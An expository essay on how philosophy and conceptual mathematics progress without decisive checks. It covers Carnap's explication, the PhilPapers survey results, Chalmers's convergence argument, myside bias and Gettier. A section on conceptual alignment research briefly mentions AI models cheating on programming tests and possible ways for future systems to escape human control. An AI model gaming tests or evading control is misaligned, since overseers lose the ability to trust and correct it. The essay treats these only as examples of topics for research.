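# How philosophy and pre-formal mathematics make progress without decisive checks

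## What counts as a decisive check, and what is left without one?

Researchers settle many questions by procedures that everyone in their field accepts, such as repeating an experiment in chemistry or reading through a proof in mathematics. Most questions in philosophy have no such procedure, and neither does the choice of the definitions and axioms from which mathematical proofs start. People have argued over such matters for centuries and have come to agree on some of them. The philosophy of mathematics and the theory of philosophical method study how they reached agreement and how far anyone should trust it.

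Take the claim that 3 times 5 is 15. Anyone who doubts it can lay out three rows of five pebbles and count.

Counting cannot establish that there is no largest prime number, but Euclid's proof does. Suppose someone offers a finite list of primes. If we multiply them all together and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so at least one prime is missing from the list. Each step is small enough to check, and a reader who has checked them all has nothing left to dispute.

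A final example is the claim that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H exactly when it makes H more probable, that is, when P(H | E) > P(H). Here P(H) is the probability of H before taking E into account, and P(H | E) is its probability given E. A calculation will settle whether the inequality holds in a particular case, and a proof will settle what follows from it. But scientists already talk about confirmation all the time and mostly understand one another, and neither a calculation nor a proof will settle whether the inequality matches what they meant by "confirms" all along.

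### The basic terms

A *decisive check* is a procedure whose result competent people accept as settling a question, such as an experiment or a proof that people can check step by step. For example, we can pass an electric current through water to see what happens. A decisive check can still give a wrong answer. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries share one, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap. But once Heawood had pointed out the faulty step, mathematicians agreed that the proof failed, and philosophers can rarely settle a dispute this way.

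A claim is *conceptual* if it concerns what a concept involves, or whether a definition or argument captures it, and no accepted procedure settles it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, similarly describe conceptual questions as ones where nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. One of their examples is whether a formal definition faithfully represents an intuitive concept.

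A question can be unsolved without being conceptual. A proof or a refutation would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of primes, though neither has been found. Many subjects include both kinds of question. Cooper and colleagues note that in voting theory, which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, while whether a given list of properties is consistent is a mathematical one.

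A *formalization* is an exact mathematical definition offered in place of an informal concept, as the inequality above is for confirmation. The *extension* of a concept or definition is the set of things it applies to, and definitions with the same extension are *equivalent*. For whole numbers, a short proof shows that "divisible by 2" and "ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" are equivalent. Proving that a formalization has the same extension as an informal concept is much harder, because the informal concept has no exact rules for a proof to start from.

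Confirmation shows the difficulty. "E confirms H" could equally well mean that E raises the probability of H or that P(H | E) is high, above 0.9 for instance. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the healthy. A positive result then raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 15%, which counts as confirmation under the first definition but not the second. The two formalizations are therefore not equivalent, and the arithmetic does not determine which of them should be called confirmation. Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who proposed both, later admitted that he had not properly distinguished them in parts of his own book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on his work.

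Proof is still useful here. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that some harmless-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. A simplified version needs only two assumptions: that a hypothesis gains support when something it entails turns out to be true, and that whatever supports a hypothesis also supports its consequences. The statement "it rained in Prague today and Venus has two moons" entails that it rained in Prague today, so if it did rain, the rain supports the whole statement. The statement also entails that Venus has two moons, so the rain supports that claim too.

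According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the assumptions concern raised probability and others concern high probability. The Prague case fits this diagnosis. The rain raises the probability of the combined statement, which could have been false for lack of rain. And a consequence is always at least as probable as the statement that entails it, so if the statement is highly probable, the consequence is too. No single reading makes both assumptions true, so the proof forces a choice but doesn't determine which one. Carnap blocked the absurd result by separating two concepts of confirmation, and Hempel blocked it with a definition that didn't use probability and violated one or more of the assumptions.

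*Convergence* is the movement of the informed community towards one answer, and it is convergence to the truth if that answer is correct. It can happen without a decisive check. The standard example is the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealized computer) can compute every function that a person could compute by rote with pencil and paper. Logicians overwhelmingly accept the thesis, although it connects an exact notion to an informal one.

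### Replacing a concept: Carnap's explication

Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to work more like the exact sciences. His work on confirmation was an example of what he called *explication*, which means replacing an inexact concept already in use with an exact new one (Carnap 1950, in *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of his chapter "On Explication").

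The work has two stages, clarification and explication. Clarification establishes which use of the old word is meant, and examples and informal remarks are enough for this. For example, "I mean salt in the household sense, not the chemist's wide one" clarifies the word, and "sodium chloride" then explicates it. Carnap complained that philosophers often skip clarification and try to say what causality or justice is before making sure that anyone shares their understanding of the word. He considered a clarification sufficient if the listener could predict how the speaker would apply the term in most simple, ordinary cases.

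The next step is to introduce the exact concept, which Carnap judged by four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. His example was "fish". He said the everyday word once meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so people who applied it to whales and seals were using it correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis* to distinguish the two. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) shortens the definition of *piscis* to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate"; Carnap also mentions breathing through gills.

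Similarity requires that the new concept can be used in place of the old one in most cases. *Piscis* still covers herring and trout but excludes whales and seals, which Carnap accepted because he allowed "considerable differences". Exactness requires explicit rules of use that tie the concept to others in the science, as *piscis* is tied to "vertebrate" and "cold-blooded". Fruitfulness is the capacity to figure in many general statements, which are empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. *Piscis* is more fruitful than the old concept because animals that live in water have rather little else in common, so few generalizations hold for all of them. Zoologists could have framed an equally exact concept that included whales. According to Carnap, they didn't because it would have supported fewer generalizations. Simplicity matters least and mainly serves to break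 ties.

Carnap held that when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they changed a rule of language rather than refuting a belief, though discoveries about animals gave them their reason for the change. He thought it made no good sense to ask whether an explication is right, in the way one can ask for the right answer to 3 times 5, because the concept being explicated was never exact. People can only ask how satisfactory an explication is and whether a rival does better. Several explications of one concept can therefore be adequate at once, as Brun points out.

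Carnap's four criteria settle less than they appear to, because they conflict with each other. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, suggest measuring dissimilarity by comparing extensions. A definition overgenerates if it includes things that the old concept excluded, and undergenerates if it excludes things that the old concept included, as *piscis* excludes whales. But they also argue that a new concept teaches people something only because it departs from the old one, so the same mismatch that makes it less similar also makes it fruitful. They give an example from the history of Greek logic. Aristotle took the debating practices of Plato's Academy and defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows of necessity. That excluded arguments from analogy and example, which debaters had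 used freely. His formal system then kept only arguments with two premises and four permitted forms of sentence. Each step made logic more exact but reduced how much of people's actual arguing it covered. Carnap did not say how to weigh such gains against the loss of similarity, so competent people can accept all four criteria and still disagree about a particular definition.

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, made a more basic complaint: replacing the concept in which someone posed a problem changes the subject. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that nobody should miss them when a better language makes them disappear. That is a fair answer for some problems, such as the muddle over rain in Prague, which went away once Carnap had two concepts in place of one. It is a poor answer when someone claims that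 a formalization has exactly the same extension as the informal concept. Anyone who claims this cannot allow considerable differences between the two, and a counterexample refutes the claim however fruitful the formalization is. Explication gives standards for replacing a concept, but a replacement can meet them without being faithful to the original.

Brun also notices that Carnap's procedure goes only from the clarified old concept to the new one, whereas in practice people go back and forth. The method of *reflective equilibrium* allows for this. Nelson Goodman described it for the rules of logic, and John Rawls named it and made it famous in moral philosophy. One starts with some general principles and some judgments about particular cases, and looks for conflicts. A person who holds that lying is always wrong, and also that it is right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding,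 has to give up one or the other. Neither principles nor judgments automatically take priority, and one keeps adjusting them until they fit together. The worry is that people who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria, each of them coherent.

### Agreement, justification and truth

Experts can agree on a claim without having good reasons for it, and they can agree on a claim that is false. People who hear that experts agree usually overlook both possibilities.

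Before the telescope, nearly all astronomers held that the Earth stands still, and they had a respectable argument. If the Earth travelled round the sun, the stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them shift. The stars do shift, but they are so far away that no one measured the effect convincingly until the 1830s. The astronomers were wrong even though they agreed and had decent evidence. Aristarchus of Samos, who had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, was right about the Earth's motion, though hardly anyone agreed with him.

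Kempe's readers accepted his argument that four colours are enough for any map. A later proof showed that the conclusion was true, but his argument was invalid.

Where a decisive check exists, claims that people agree on tend also to be justified and true, because the check gives people their reason to agree and anyone who suspects an error knows where to look for it. Without a check, agreement may come from good arguments, but it may also come from shared training, deference to a famous name, or dissenters leaving the field. These can look much the same from the outside, so a community's agreement on a conceptual claim is weak evidence until one knows how it came about.

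In Carnap's fish example, zoologists could agree on *piscis*, and have excellent reasons for choosing it, even if there was no correct way to redraw the boundary. So before asking whether people have converged on the right answer to a conceptual question, we have to ask whether it has a right answer.

### Conceptual work on AI alignment

These questions now matter in practice because AI systems have begun to produce research, including research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Cooper and colleagues observe that AI models have improved rapidly at coding and mathematics, where models can get verifiable feedback. They think the main obstacle to similar improvement in conceptual reasoning is the lack of known answers.

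Plenty of alignment research can be checked in the ordinary scientific way. If someone claims that a training method makes a model cheat less often on programming tests, other researchers can run the method and count how often the model cheats. But suppose an AI system proposes a definition of deception, or a list of the ways a future system might escape human control. Researchers can think and argue about whether the definition covers the cases that matter, or whether the list leaves something out, but at present they may have little else to go on.

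The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *conceptual alignment research* for alignment research that neither experiments nor formal methods can readily evaluate. The definition depends on how people can evaluate the work, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions, so an equally testable breakthrough in alignment would not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

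## How much do philosophers agree, and does disagreement mean little progress?

Philosophers have worked on conceptual questions for longer than anyone else, so their record is the obvious place to see how far people get without a decisive check. Some philosophers find that record embarrassing. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers takes it as obvious that philosophy makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. Much of the recent debate responds to his argument that it falls short.

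### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers claims that philosophers have not converged to the truth on the big questions of their field nearly as much as scientists have on theirs. A field's big questions are the ones its members would call big. Philosophers would probably list how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god, whether we have free will, and what the fundamental principles of morality are. Chalmers measures convergence over a period by how much agreement grew on whichever answer was most popular at the end, and compares philosophy with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period.

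The journal version, *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), adds that only questions that were big at the start of the period count. Without this rule, every field would seem to make little progress, since people call a question big partly because they still disagree about it. For example, a survey that asked physicists only about the interpretation of quantum mechanics would make them seem to agree on very little.

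The argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers have not converged on the big questions to the extent that scientists have.
2. If they have not, then they have not converged to the truth to that extent either.

The second premise is less trivial than it looks. If scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods while philosophers slowly moved towards the right answers, philosophy would show less convergence than science but more convergence to the truth. To rule this out, Chalmers assumes only that convergence among scientists is at least as likely to be on the truth as convergence among philosophers.

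To answer the objection that most scientific theories eventually turn out to be false, Chalmers asks coarser questions, each with a few options that cover all the possibilities. For example, physicists have changed their theory of the atom several times, but for about a century they have agreed that matter consists of atoms.

The remaining premise, the first, is an empirical claim about what people believe. Testing it properly would require surveys of both philosophers and scientists from 1809 and 1909, which nobody carried out. Chalmers offers a smaller comparison. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set them in 1900, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and have come close on almost none.

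This comparison is suggestive, but the two lists were also chosen differently. Hilbert picked problems he expected mathematicians to solve, while Russell was writing an introduction to questions that philosophers had already failed to settle for centuries.

### What the surveys found

In 2009 Chalmers and David Bourget ran the PhilPapers survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views on 30 questions. They wrote to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, and 931 people (about 47%) took part. The departments were mostly in the analytic tradition, which is dominant in English-speaking countries. Respondents could accept or lean towards one of the listed answers, or give some other reply, such as that the question was too ambiguous.

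Only one view, that there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken, had more than 80% support. The leading view had between 70% and 80% on three questions, between 60% and 70% on three more, and less than 60% on the remaining 23. Deontology, which bases morality on duties, was the most popular theory in ethics, with 26%.

These figures somewhat exaggerate how much philosophers contradict each other, because a view can fall short of 60% when many philosophers have no opinion on it. On the nature of time, for example, 58% gave one of the other replies, which included not knowing the issue well enough.

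Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with a much wider population of 7,685 philosophers. It covered the regular staff of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. It now had 100 questions, 40 of which everyone answered. One of the 40 asked respondents to rate each philosophical method on a list separately. Among the other 39, the leading view had more than 60% support on 11 and more than 80% on none.

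To see whether opinions had shifted, Bourget and Chalmers picked out 100 departments similar to those surveyed in 2009. In these departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27%) responded.

| Question | Leading view in 2009 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-sceptical realism | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Science | Scientific realism | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| God | Atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Is there a priori knowledge (knowledge independent of experience)? | Yes | 71.1% | 74.8% |
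| Free will | Compatible with determinism | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Ethical theory | Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |

In these departments, the most popular view had more than 60% support on seven of the shared questions in 2009 and on eight in 2020. One view had more than 80% support in both years.

Bourget and Chalmers measured the shifts by *swing*, the change in the gap between an answer's support and the average support for all the listed answers to that question. For example, between 2009 and 2020, support for classical logic, the standard textbook system, fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, while support for non-classical logic rose from 15.4% to 17.0%. Non-classical logic therefore went from 18.1 points below the average to 11.4 below it, a swing of 6.7 points in its favour. Hardly any of this came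 from new supporters of non-classical logic. It mostly reflects a rise in other replies, and the 2020 form made it easier to endorse more than one answer.

The largest swing on any question was 7.5 points, away from the view that "know" sets the same standard in every context. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton note in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that among philosophers who answered both times, the biggest gain for a view already in the lead was only 2.1 points. But eleven years is a short time in a subject where people still debate Aristotle's views.

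Respondents to such surveys are not a random sample. In 2020, specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related areas were overrepresented by about half, and women were underrepresented by about a quarter. Correcting for specialism and gender lowered support for scientific realism from 68.5% to 64.7%, but few figures moved by more than three points. Bourget and Chalmers could not correct for traits they had no data on for people who didn't reply. The questions came almost entirely from English-language analytic philosophy, so the surveys provide little evidence about philosophers outside that tradition.

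What philosophers agree on depends a great deal on which of them one counts as experts. Among those who chose between theism and atheism in the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17% of the other respondents. Studying the arguments may lead people to believe in God, or believers may be more likely to study the arguments, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

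### How bad is it?

Chalmers sees some hope. He guesses that if the drift towards atheism and physicalism is towards the truth, 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

Peter van Inwagen, whose remarks inspired Chalmers's argument, is gloomier. He wrote in 2004 that philosophers agree on almost no thesis, and that any exceptions are negative, such as the thesis that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. He granted that physicists at the cutting edge disagree just as much, but they have a large body of settled theory behind them. He said that in philosophy the cutting edge "is pretty much the whole of it".

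Even van Inwagen's example of agreement is less settled than he supposed. In the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered a question on the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief. Some of them may have meant only that it is roughly right.

Van Inwagen later argued that no philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion succeeds. He counted an argument as successful only if it would convince ideal reasoners who began with no opinion, even with an ideal opponent there to answer it. Surveys of actual philosophers can't establish his claim because, as Chalmers replies, human beings are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show what ideal reasoners would do.

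Eric Dietrich went further still in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*. Pessimists like him point out, with some justification, that philosophers rarely abandon theories as completely as scientists do. In the eighteenth century most chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but by the early 1800s chemists had abandoned the theory. The nearest philosophical equivalent may be the theory that we directly perceive mental items called sense data, such as a bent shape when a straight stick looks bent in water. Russell and other leading philosophers of the early twentieth century held it, but in 2009 it had 3% support. Some philosophers still accepted the theory, but its decline is hard to reconcile with the claim that philosophy makes no progress at all, unless the philosophers who gave up sense data were wrong.

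### Have philosophers answered the old questions?

Daniel Stoljar is optimistic about progress in philosophy and thinks we judge it by the wrong questions. Dellsén and colleagues report his view that there has been "considerable convergence on how to answer the earlier big questions", which we overlook because new problems now go by the same names as the old ones. For example, according to Stoljar, there have been several mind–body problems, and philosophers agree on how to solve at least some of them.

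The mind–body problem shows how this could happen. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a material body. Most philosophers today don't believe in such souls, so they don't need an answer. When they talk about the mind–body problem, they often mean a different question, namely why brain activity comes with conscious experience. Anyone who went by the name alone would conclude that philosophers had been stuck on one problem for nearly four centuries.

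As Stoljar points out, Bourget and Chalmers asked in their surveys about questions that philosophers still argue over, and a question that everyone considered settled was unlikely to be included. We can therefore learn very little from the surveys about how many of the big questions of the past philosophers have answered.

But Chalmers's thesis is about those past questions. He accepts that philosophers have settled some of them, perhaps including whether all people are equal and whether certain versions of idealism are tenable. He claims only that scientists have settled a larger proportion of theirs. To refute him, Stoljar would need to list the big questions of 1809 or 1909 and count how many have been answered. He couldn't count a question as answered just because philosophers dropped it, since they sometimes do that out of boredom.

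Bryan Frances gives a different reason for optimism, which is that philosophers who disagree widely on some questions agree widely on others. Chalmers concedes this. He thinks philosophers collectively know a good deal about smaller questions, which views follow from which, and how particular arguments bear on particular conclusions, but he doesn't think this knowledge answers the big questions.

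Philosophers have converged poorly on free will and God, which is disappointing if we want to know whether we have free will. But this is only weak evidence that they would fail to converge on a definition, because whether a particular definition captures a particular concept is usually a much smaller question.

### Can a field make progress while its members disagree?

Stoljar and Frances both try to show that philosophers agree more than they seem to. Dellsén and colleagues instead ask why disagreement should count against progress, and find two arguments that it does.

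One argument starts from the fact that disagreement should make us less confident. Suppose two friends equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets £43 while the other gets £45. Neither should be sure of their answer. Likewise, if equally capable experts are evenly divided on a question, perhaps none of them is justified in believing their answer, and a field whose members have no justified answer has made no progress.

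Dellsén and colleagues accept that disagreement may well remove justification, but deny that progress requires justification. In a young science where every previous theory has failed, researchers have good reason to distrust their latest theory too. But if that theory is right, it would be very odd to say that they had made no progress.

The other argument is that a divided field has no collective answer, and so cannot have progressed towards one. Suppose a field has an answer once 80% of its experts accept it. A rise in support from 75% to 85% would then give the field an answer, but a rise from 65% to 75% would not. Dellsén and colleagues see no reason why only the first rise should count as progress. I think this is a good objection to inferring a lack of progress from disagreement, but it doesn't affect Chalmers's thesis, since he measures convergence by degrees and counts small amounts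 of it as progress.

Dellsén and colleagues then describe an account on which a field progresses when its experts' answers get closer to the truth on average. On this account, progress can occur while agreement falls. For example, suppose 100 experts all accept a theory that scores 0.4 for closeness to the truth, and then 50 of them switch to a theory that scores 0.8. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the experts used to be unanimous and are now evenly split.

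They also sketch an account based on understanding, in which a field progresses when it publishes information that enables people to understand the subject better, whether or not the experts believe it. A correct theory of ethics in an obscure journal could count as progress even if every reader rejected it.

Both accounts seem coherent to me, but neither helps much if someone wants to use the results. I assigned the scores in the example myself. Real experts don't know which theory scores 0.8, and those who stayed with the old theory think their colleagues have gone backwards. Dellsén and colleagues admit this, and conclude that people have exaggerated the threat disagreement poses to progress and underrated the threat it poses to our ability to recognise progress. The second threat affects anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a philosophical claim.

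### Would agreement be evidence of truth?

Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that for many questions, agreement among philosophers would give us no reason to think they were right.

She starts from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But a majority is worth listening to only if its members do better than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

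Smith doubts that philosophers do better than chance, despite their expert training, because of *myside bias*, the tendency to treat evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later research found that intelligent people are no less prone to this bias, and some of it suggests that they are better at justifying what they already thought.

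If philosophers mostly end up where they began, their chance of being right depends on whether they began with the right view, which we can't check without already knowing the answer. Smith allows that the bias should be weaker on abstract and narrow questions, since few people arrive at university with convictions about modal logic. But students pick up convictions quickly. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his peers at Oxford believed in the analytic–synthetic distinction, between statements that are true by meaning alone and those that are not. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard did not believe in it, and W. V. Quine, the distinction's most famous critic, taught there.

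I think Smith is right that a bare headcount is weak evidence, but her argument suggests that we can learn more from how people came to agree. Myside bias makes people keep the views they have, so it can't easily explain why someone abandons a view they had publicly defended. If a field starts out divided and the opponents of a view accept it one by one, something other than myside bias must have changed their minds, and it may well have been the arguments. If the opponents instead retire and are replaced by people who learned the view as students, the agreement is much weaker evidence.

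Grace Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, questions whether we should hope for agreement. She imagines two large communities of philosophers that last as long as we like. In one, nearly everyone gives the same answers to the fundamental questions and argues only about the details. In the other, no consensus lasts. Helton finds it obvious that the community that agrees is not ideal, while the other might be.

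She considers two explanations for this reaction. Either something really is wrong with a philosophical community that converges, or our present methods are so inadequate that we can't imagine how good philosophers could use them to reach agreement. On the second explanation, philosophy is at a stage like that of science before it became science. Helton remains neutral between the two. I find the first hard to accept as a general rule, since someone who imagines a community in permanent agreement may be imagining a dogmatic one. If the members had excellent reasons for their answers and listened to every objection, it's not clear to me what would be wrong with their community.

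### Why arguments seldom settle a question

Chalmers's immediate explanation for low convergence is that philosophical arguments nearly always have a premise that opponents can reject without paying much for it. His own best-known argument is an example. A *zombie*, in the philosopher's sense, is a creature physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. The argument can be put like this:

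1. We can coherently conceive of zombies.
2. If we can coherently conceive of them, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, then physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

In 2009, 16% of the philosophers surveyed rejected the first premise, saying that zombies were inconceivable. Another 36% rejected the second, saying that zombies were conceivable but not possible. Only 23% thought that zombies were possible. So about half the respondents rejected one of the premises, but they disagreed about which one.

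Both ways of rejecting the argument need defending. Someone who rejects the second premise has to explain how we can conceive of something impossible, but they can point to other cases where this seems to happen. For example, we can apparently imagine finding out that water isn't H₂O, although many philosophers think that water could not have been anything else. By contrast, someone who rejected Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime would have to deny something like the claim that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, and nobody would take them seriously.

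According to Chalmers, philosophers often reject an argument's conclusion first and then look for a premise to deny. In doing so, they discover what else their view commits them to. More sophisticated versions of the view replace the crude ones, so the arguments lead to what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", but whole positions such as physicalism or utilitarianism almost never disappear.

Scientists can protect their theories in the same way. When experiments went against the phlogiston theory, its defenders revised it, some by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight. Eventually the revisions became too much for other chemists to accept. Scientists broadly share a sense of when a theory is no longer worth saving, while philosophers mostly do not.

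Bringing scientific results into philosophy also helps less than one might hope. According to the theory of relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now, and physics gives no reason to prefer one observer's answer. This seems to count strongly against *presentism*, the view that only the present exists. But concluding that presentism is false requires a further premise, roughly that if physics doesn't identify a unique present, there isn't one, and a presentist can deny that premise. In 2020, about 18% of those who answered the question still accepted or leaned toward presentism.

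This explains how disagreement survives, but not why philosophers have so few premises that everyone accepts. A popular answer is that when people find a reliable method for a philosophical question, the question leaves philosophy. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all began as parts of philosophy. Russell observed in 1912 that a subject stops being called philosophy once definite knowledge about it becomes possible. If so, philosophy will always look unsuccessful, because questions stop counting as philosophy once they can be answered.

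Chalmers thinks this is partly right, but the new sciences often left the big questions in philosophy when they split off. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. Even if the questions that remain are bound to be the hard ones, we still want to know what makes these particular questions hard.

Some philosophical disputes last because the participants use a word in different ways. William James told a story about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man has gone round the squirrel if that means being north, then east, then south, then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once we separate these meanings, there is nothing left to argue about. Chalmers thinks debates about free will are partly like this,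 but he doesn't think the mind–body problem is.

In other cases there may be no fact of the matter for people to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this idea about ethics, but it can't easily explain all the disagreement. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts, and that question could have an answer even if moral questions don't.

The distance of philosophical claims from observation doesn't seem enough to explain why philosophers disagree, because the claims of pure mathematics are also far from observation and mathematicians agree all the time. Philosophers may also have stronger incentives to disagree than scientists do, since endorsing a colleague's theory does little for their reputation. But as Chalmers says, it's hard to believe that incentives alone explain the difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem.

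Finally, human minds may not be suited to philosophy. Colin McGinn suggests that natural selection never favoured an aptitude for it. But natural selection never favoured an aptitude for abstract algebra either, so his suggestion needs a further explanation of why we can do algebra and not philosophy. Chalmers thinks all these explanations may be partly right, but that nobody has yet identified what is special about philosophical questions.

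### Debate with no last word

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and the nature of philosophy, describes philosophy as a debate that never has to stop. A correct proof ends an argument in mathematics, but in philosophy someone may always think of a new consideration that changes our minds, however long the debate has lasted.

Dai compares this with computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A computer can take an extremely long time to find the prime factors of a number with several hundred digits, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly *NP*.

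To show that the first player in a complicated board game can force a win, it isn't enough to produce a good opening move. The first player also needs an answer to every possible reply, and so on until the game ends. If there is a reasonable limit on the number of moves, this problem belongs to a larger class called *PSPACE*, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A debate with a limited number of turns has the same structure. Working out in advance which side ought to win may be very hard, but a judge who watches two perfect debaters only has to wait until the end to find out.

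If the number of turns is unlimited, the judge loses even that guarantee, because the side that is ahead after a thousand turns might be behind one turn later. Philosophy would then be harder to check than either the factoring problem or the board game.

This is only an analogy, since nobody has defined philosophical questions precisely enough to prove which complexity class they belong to. Philosophers also sometimes stop arguing, as they more or less did about sense data. But the analogy fits well in that they never know for certain that they were justified in stopping.

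### Would more or better philosophers help?

Whether more philosophers would make more progress depends on why the remaining questions are unsolved. If it's because philosophers haven't yet found methods for them, more philosophers would have more chances to find some. We might not notice the improvement in philosophy itself, because the questions they solved would move to other departments.

If the disagreement is verbal, careful philosophers could make progress without being unusually clever, mainly by asking each other what they mean. If a question has no true answer, even brilliant philosophers could at most agree that it has none.

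Having more philosophers would do little about deniable premises. They would produce more arguments but also more ways around them, and the disagreement could become even more sophisticated. Better philosophers would help if people who deny true premises are making mistakes that better reasoners would notice, but the evidence we have isn't encouraging. Chalmers observes that the ablest philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as everyone else, and Smith's evidence suggests that extra intelligence doesn't make people more impartial. It might be more useful to find people who don't mind which answer is correct. Chalmers suspects that his argument that a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind persuaded more people than his arguments against physicalism, because fewer people had already made up their minds about it.

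If Dai is right, more or faster debaters would get through the considerations sooner, which would be useful, but they still wouldn't know how many were left.

The explanation that leaves the most room for better reasoners to make progress is that humans are not clever enough. Van Inwagen argues that there must be some level of intelligence at which a species could answer the big questions. We can't be far above that level, or we would have made more progress by now, and it would be a strange coincidence if we were exactly at it, so we are probably below it. Chalmers replies that a coincidence of this kind has already happened. Humans seem to be only just clever enough for advanced mathematics and science, yet over time they have answered an enormous range of questions in both, so philosophy may be within reach too. Chalmers adds that if van Inwagen is right, people might still get the answers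 by improving their own intelligence or by building artificial minds that surpass it.

Chalmers thinks that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned perfectly could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. But he doesn't claim to know whether humans could ever get close enough to that ideal, which he says is another big philosophical question that philosophers haven't answered.

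## Which philosophical claims did win acceptance, and how?

Philosophers sometimes persuade nearly all their colleagues, usually by showing that someone else's theory is wrong. If Chalmers is right that most philosophical arguments settle nothing because opponents can easily deny a premise, the successful ones should leave opponents with little to deny. Edmund Gettier, Alonzo Church and Bertrand Russell each made such an argument in three pages or fewer.

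### Gettier and the definition of knowledge

In the 1950s several philosophers defined knowledge as something like justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows something exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. This sounds reasonable, because nobody can know something false, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) gave two examples of justified true beliefs that aren't knowledge. In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and he has good reasons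 for it, but it is true because of coins he never counted. Gettier concluded that Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

The argument does have premises that someone could deny. Gettier assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is when he believes that Jones will get the job. He also assumed that if we are justified in believing something and correctly deduce a consequence from it, we are justified in believing the consequence. The first assumption is hard to deny, because without it hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything about the future. Someone could instead insist that Smith does know, but few philosophers wanted to say that.

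*Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports that most philosophers who read Gettier's paper agreed that the definition was in serious trouble, and that journals soon published many more cases of the same kind. Roderick Chisholm, who had held one of the definitions Gettier attacked, spent years revising it.

The 2020 survey showed that a minority still disagrees. Crispin Sartwell argued that true belief is enough for knowledge, even without justification. Brian Weatherson argued that a simple and systematic theory might be right even if it conflicts with our judgments about a few odd cases. Some historians of philosophy also doubt that justified true belief was ever the traditional definition of knowledge, so Gettier may have overturned less than is usually thought.

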